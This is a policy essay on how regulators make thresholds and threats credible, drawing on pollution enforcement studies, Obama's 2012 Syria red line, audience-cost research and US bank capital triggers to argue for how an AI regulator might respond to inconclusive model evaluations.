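In *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when promises led to better conduct at American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when inspectors regularly kept a close watch on them and their competitors, and when they had made those promises without being explicitly threatened with a sanction.

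A company that makes a promise under threat may mainly want to end the threat, and the promise alone may do that. A company that volunteers is more likely to have managers who believe in the policy and can cite regular inspections to justify spending money on it. But regulators do not threaten facilities at random, so part of the difference may come from which facilities they threaten. Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Self-regulation therefore works worst for the companies that most need to change, and Short and Toffel conclude that it cannot replace deterrence-based enforcement.

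Companies did change under a threat in the two price cases, probably because of what they had to do to satisfy politicians. Card issuers had to lower a published rate, and drug companies had to hold down a published price. But a facility that promises better internal checks can satisfy a regulator with a document, and only someone who visits will learn whether the checks take place. For AI developers, this suggests that evaluators with routine access would do more to make a safety framework effective than the threat of a law that led the company to write it.

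### One fine and the other plants in the state

When a regulator fines one company, others see that it is willing to impose fines. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, measured how this affects compliance among American pulp and paper mills that discharge into water. They estimate that one additional fine lowers the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other plants in the state is almost as strong as on the fined plant.

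The reduction is proportionally large, but violations were already rare. In an average month, roughly 98% of plants met the limits on two common kinds of pollution. At that rate, a state with 100 plants would have about 24 monthly violations a year, and one more fine would reduce them to about eight.

Shimshack and Ward attribute the effect to the regulator's reputation. Each plant manager has to guess how strict the state is, and a fine against a neighbour is better evidence than a statement of policy. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect on compliance, and an extra fine improved it substantially more than an extra inspection. These estimates come from enforcement records rather than an experiment. If states issue more fines when violations are unusually common, some of the later improvement might have happened anyway.

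Fines can affect even plants that already comply. Discharges vary partly by chance, so a manager who fears a fine has a reason to keep the average well below the limit. Pulp and paper plants have discharged only about half of the organic pollution they were allowed. Here the legal limit is exact and the uncertainty is in the discharges, but a developer that did not know exactly where a threshold was might leave a similar margin.

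### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested inspections in an experiment on 960 plants in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required officials to assign the extra visits at random.

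An earlier version of the study by Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in this group were more than twice as likely as the others to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But these plants complied only slightly more often, and the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, whose emissions were five times the legal limit.

The likely reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When officials choose which plants to inspect, half get fewer than one inspection a year, while those expected to be the dirtiest may get ten. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Doubling the number of inspections by adding random ones would therefore prevent only a third more pollution. Officials in the experiment could still choose where to make their usual visits, but these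 made up a smaller share of the total.

The random visits also had milder consequences. In the 2014 working paper, Duflo and colleagues analyzed 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator. They found that the average inspection in the treatment group imposed about half the cost of an ordinary one, because the regulator largely reserved its costly measures for extreme polluters. A moderately dirty plant could therefore receive more citations and learn that they had few consequences.

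The study finds that better monitoring would reduce emissions, but officials' judgement was useful even with poor information about how much each plant polluted. This supports letting an AI regulator decide which models to examine most closely. But officials could also use that freedom to spare a favoured company, as critics of Washington's secret framework fear.

### Detection, penalty and reputation

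The American fines and the Indian inspections changed different parts of a company's expected penalty, which is roughly the chance that the regulator detects a violation, times the chance that a penalty follows, times the size of the penalty. If these are 20%, 4% and $100,000, the expected penalty is $800. Doubling the chance of detection raises it to $1,600, while raising the chance of a penalty after detection from 4% to 20% raises it to $4,000.

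Detecting more violations does little if companies don't expect consequences. American plants regularly report their own discharges to the regulator, so it could already detect most violations. Plants were less sure whether the state would act, and a fine showed all of them that it would. In Gujarat, the extra inspections mostly detected violations that the regulator was unlikely to punish heavily.

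The studies also differ in what they could measure. Duflo and colleagues compared plants that received extra inspections with other plants under the same regulator. If the extra inspections had worried every manager in the state, both groups would have improved and the comparison would not have shown the effect. Shimshack and Ward measured this kind of statewide effect. Extra inspections may therefore help a regulator's reputation more than the experiment shows, although other companies have little to fear from citations that carry small penalties.

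It was easy to see whether the card issuers and drug companies had changed their prices. Congress had shown that it might pass a law that would have reduced their profits for years, and the companies changed their prices although Congress never imposed anything. Chemical companies' emissions were also on public record, but their industry association had no penalty that it was willing to use. A threat can replace an actual penalty for a while if companies believe it and anyone can see whether they have responded.

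An AI regulator would have so few frontier developers to watch that it could inspect them all. Choosing the right company would therefore matter less than it did in Gujarat, and choosing the right model and test would matter more. All the developers would hear about a penalty against one of them within hours. No developer appears to have paid a fine under California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act so far, so the first fine could influence developers far more than its size suggests. If a court threw out the first case, they would learn from that too.

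## Whether a line binds the government that draws it

Mill managers, bankers and currency traders all had to guess whether an official would carry out a warning. Once someone crosses the line, the official must either impose a penalty that also hurts the government or back down in public. INSS (2022), an Israeli institute for security studies, argues that a country that declares a red line deliberately limits its own freedom of action, especially if it threatens punishment. But a vague line, like the one President Barack Obama drew for Syria in 2012, may limit the country very little. American bank supervisors, by contrast, have worked since the 1990s under numerical thresholds that require them to act.

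### Obama's warning to Syria

On 20 August 2012, during Syria's civil war, a reporter asked Obama whether he might use the US military, if only to keep Syria's chemical weapons safe. Obama replied that his red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", according to the White House transcript. He said this would change his "calculus" and that there would be "enormous consequences".

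Obama didn't say how many weapons make "a whole bunch", how much proof he would need or what he would do. Officials soon clarified that they did not mind if Syria moved weapons to secure them, but would object if it moved them on a large scale and left them vulnerable to capture, according to The World's *Obama administration draws bright red line, warns Syria against using, moving WMDs* (2013).

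Smaller attacks followed. In April 2013, the White House told senators that US intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that Syria's government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. Obama said confirmed use would be a "game changer". When a reporter asked if that meant military action, he said he would have to "rethink the range of options", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama’s ‘red line’ on Syria grows softer* (2013). In June, the White House concluded that the government had used chemical weapons several times, and promised the rebels more support.

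On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Obama announced plans for air strikes "limited in duration and scope", then asked Congress to approve them, which it never did. In September, he unexpectedly reached an agreement with Russia, Syria's ally, to remove Syria's chemical weapons without force (Providence (2021)). By the end of June 2014, Syria had shipped out the chemical weapons material it had declared.

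### Did the line fail?

Obama's critics think it plainly did. Donald Trump called the episode "a disaster", and Marco Rubio, then a senator, saw "generational and reputational damage" (both quoted in Zakaria, *Trump’s red lines mean nothing now*). The warning was meant to stop Syria from using chemical weapons, but Syria used them repeatedly. The agreement didn't end their use either. International investigators later concluded that government forces had dropped chlorine in 2014 and 2015 and used sarin again in 2017.

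Obama later called his decision not to strike Syria his most courageous in foreign policy, as Providence recounts. His defenders can point out that a short bombing campaign would have left Syria with most of its chemical weapons, while the threat of one led it to hand over a large stock it had kept for decades.

A threat can produce a concession even after it has failed to deter. Suppose Syria's government valued its arsenal at 40 and expected a strike to do damage worth 100. It would keep the weapons as long as it thought the chance of a strike was below 40%. It might have put that chance at 10% after Obama's remark in 2012 and at 60% after the announcement that followed Ghouta. A clear refusal by Congress could have lowered it again. The United States therefore had a short time to offer not to strike if Syria gave up the weapons.

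The timing supports this account, because Syria agreed to give up the weapons only after Obama had prepared a strike, a year after he first mentioned a red line. The 2012 remark helped somewhat if it made the Ghouta attack harder for him to ignore. But he had not answered earlier, smaller attacks with force, so the scale of Ghouta may have mattered more than anything he had said.

It is harder to judge whether the episode weakened American threats elsewhere. Harvey and Mitton, in *Fighting for Credibility*, ask whether a reputation for resolve carries over from one opponent, region or issue to another. If it does not, Syria's neighbours and rivals learned less from Obama's decision than his critics assume.

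### What leaders pay for an empty threat

Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the political damage a leader suffers at home after making a foreign threat and then backing down. In theory, audience costs make a public threat believable, because a president who would lose votes by backing down has a reason to fight, and the opponent knows it.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that such costs exist. In its survey experiments, some people read about a president who threatened force and then backed down, and others read about a president who stayed out of the crisis from the start. People disapproved more of the president who made the empty threat, and their disapproval was greater the further the president had escalated before backing down.

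However, a leader deciding whether to back down also has to consider the consequences of fighting. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, note that Tomz did not compare backing down with fighting, so they measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. If backing down from a threat would lower a president's approval by 10 points but an unpopular war would lower it by 15, the 10-point loss would not be enough to make the president fight.

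Historical evidence for audience costs is much weaker. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for them in crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Voters seemed to care more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched the leader's earlier words. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. This fits Syria, where polls showed that more Americans opposed a strike than supported it.

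One objection is that leaders may avoid bluffing precisely when the punishment would be severe, which would leave historians few examples to find. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders avoid bluffs mainly because an empty threat is bad policy, and only secondarily because they fear looking inconsistent. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* extends Tomz's design to leaders who promise to stay out of a conflict and then join it, which suggests a way to separate these motives. If voters value consistency for its own sake, they should punish these leaders too.

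Vagueness further reduces the political penalty for not following through. If a leader warns that unspecified consequences might follow some ill-defined act, voters cannot easily show that the leader broke a promise. The leader can claim that the threat did not cover what the opponent did, or that a minor response already fulfilled it. Obama used a related argument after Ghouta when he presented the red line as the international community's. An analyst quoted by McClatchy called this political "spin".

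Leaders also have a better reason to be vague. They use a crisis to find out how much risk the other side will accept, and a leader who makes an unambiguous threat too early may have to fight an unnecessary war. Snyder and Borghard note that leaders who issued clear ultimatums had almost always already decided to fight.

### Advancing without crossing the line

The other side can exploit this freedom to wait. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, studied how states make gains by fait accompli, taking something before anyone can stop them. They look for gray areas in an opponent's red line and take as much as they can without clearly crossing it. In his data on territorial crises, two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries.

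How much this tells us depends on how common gray areas are. If they made up a fifth of all possible targets, a typical gray area would have been eight times as likely to be seized as any other target, but there would be no difference if they made up two-thirds. Altman does find that gray areas make it easier to gain territory without provoking a war.

Syria's small attacks in 2013 fell into a gray area because nobody had said whether a little sarin counted as "a whole bunch". The Syrian government could have concluded from the mild response that somewhat larger attacks were safe, though this does not prove that it planned the Ghouta attack on that basis. After the agreement, chlorine was another gray area because it has ordinary industrial uses and Syria could keep it.

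Limits on nuclear programmes have similar weaknesses and are closer to AI thresholds because they also concern a capability. A government might draw its line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. Altman and Miller examine how a country can still advance its programme under each line while limiting the punishment.

A more precise statement may not be enough to bind a government. A presentation of Altman's research from NSI (2018), a US research company, describes a clear declared policy as "no panacea" and tripwires as often preferable. Its example is West Berlin, where the Western allies stationed troops during the Cold War. The troops could not have held the city against a Soviet invasion, but an attack would have killed American soldiers and made it very hard for a president to do nothing. A tripwire like this limits the government's choice in advance, whereas Obama could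 still choose whether to respond after Ghouta.

### Numbers that oblige supervisors to act

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, proposed a "tripwire system" for bank supervisors in 1991. A wave of failures in the 1980s had cost the deposit insurance funds more than an estimated $125 billion, according to GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996). GAO reviewed 72 cases for *Bank Supervision* and found that supervisors could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of them. Banks were more likely to improve when supervisors used their strongest measures.

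GAO wanted to tie the tripwires to specific unsafe practices. The law Congress passed later that year relied mainly on capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or their insurer bear any. The law's procedure, called prompt corrective action, sorts banks into five categories. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the capital ratios, which had not changed since 1992. Risk-weighted ratios count risky loans more heavily than safe assets, and core capital is the part that absorbs losses most reliably.

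| Category | Total capital (risk-weighted) | Core capital (risk-weighted) | Core capital (share of average assets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more (3% for some top-rated banks) |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
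| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

A bank has to pass all three tests to count as adequately capitalized. One with ratios of 9%, 6% and 3.5% would be undercapitalized because the last ratio is too low.

An undercapitalized bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital. Supervisors take harsher measures as its capital ratios fall, and they generally have to close a critically undercapitalized bank within 90 days. Congress mainly took away supervisors' freedom to wait, and left them free to act earlier. For example, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, they can treat an unsafe bank as if it were in a lower capital category.

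### What happened after 2007

More than 300 banks failed between 2007 and GAO's 2011 report, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the insurance fund. From January 2006 to September 2010, the period GAO examined, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, all at a loss to the fund, and the median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the procedure, with a median loss of 29.1%. After GAO accounted for the banks' financial condition, the procedure seemed to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but that difference could be due to chance.

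This comparison covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any failures the law prevented. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the triggers. Supervisors also valued the 90-day deadline because it helped state officials close a bank despite political pressure and gave buyers time to inspect it. But of the 569 banks that fell below the line, only 30 were still open, adequately capitalized and off the official list of problem banks by the end of the period.

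The triggers came late because capital is a lagging measure. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 million and capital of $8 million, and borrowers stop repaying some of its loans. Its capital ratio stays at 8% until it records a loss. If it then writes off $7 million, it has $1 million of capital against $93 million of assets, a ratio of about 1.1%. On that measure, the bank drops from the highest category to the lowest in one step. Of the banks that went through the procedure and failed, 40% were already below the "undercapitalized" level when they first entered it, so supervisors never got to use the mildest stage on them.

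Bad loans were an earlier warning sign. At the start of 2008, troubled loans and repossessed property made up 4.5% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.3% at similar healthy banks. Most of those banks failed in 2009 and 2010.

Supervisors had seen many of the problems. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a supervisor's watch list within two years of failure, typically for 631 days. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no other enforcement action until their last 180 days. Later in the crisis, supervisors acted sooner. The inspectors general of the banking agencies concluded that supervisors had applied the capital rule appropriately, but that its reliance on capital limited its effect (Federal Reserve OIG (2011)). The rule's numbers therefore bound supervisors but did not make them use the freedom they still had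 to act earlier.

GAO recommended considering additional triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) proposes a ratio based on assets that no longer earn their expected income, which the public could also use as a warning. But an earlier trigger also catches more banks that would have survived. GAO used a statistical model and data from early 2008 to estimate the chance that a bank would fail within a year. The average was 20% for banks that later failed without triggering the procedure and 3% for healthy banks. If the 20% estimate was accurate, intervening at every bank with that level of risk would be unnecessary in four cases out of five.

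### When an AI evaluation is inconclusive

An AI regulator with a vague threshold could respond to an unclear test result by asking for better proof, as Obama did in April 2013. More tests might show that the model is harmless, but in the meantime the developer can train or release a series of slightly stronger models, none of which clearly crosses the line. The regulator's best chance to bring in outside inspectors may come just after a serious breach, when the developer expects a penalty and might accept inspections to avoid it. By then, the harm the threshold was meant to prevent may already have happened.

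A numerical trigger would stop the regulator from waiting indefinitely, but how early the regulator acts would depend on the measure. Confirmed injuries or successful attacks would lag, much as bank capital does. Test scores come earlier but are less reliable, as OpenAI found when Astra passed some of its biology tests and failed others. If the law requires action only after a test proves that a model is dangerous, the regulator can cite an inconclusive result as a reason to do nothing. Congress could instead require action whenever the developer cannot rule out that its model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have already acted voluntarily on that basis.

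The regulator should then choose its order by weighing the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would cause $50 billion of harm, and either extra safeguards or a long halt would prevent it. Safeguards that cost $500 million are worthwhile if the model has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. A halt that costs $10 billion is worthwhile only if that chance is above 20% and cheaper safeguards would not work. An inconclusive test could therefore justify restrictions on customers even when it doesn't justify stopping the developer's research. The bank law has similar steps, though many banks fell too fast for supervisors to use them all.

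Broad powers alone may not lead a regulator to act early. Bank supervisors had such powers and often used them late. The European AI Office can restrict a model but has so far mostly asked for information. A law could leave the decision to the regulator but require it, within 30 days of an inconclusive evaluation, either to order safeguards or to publish its reasons for not doing so.

The law should probably leave the exact test to the regulator, because an AI test could become outdated in a year or two. Central banks could quickly abandon unemployment thresholds they had set themselves, but the capital triggers stayed the same for almost two decades, even though researchers had warned in the 1990s that the triggers would take effect too late.

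A mandatory trigger would also be harder to enforce against a frontier developer than against a typical failed bank. The banks that failed after going through the procedure had median assets of $263 million. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks were more likely to get financial help or extra time to raise capital. A leading AI developer would have more customers and political influence than a small bank, and the government might depend on its models, so officials would face much more pressure to find that the trigger did not apply.
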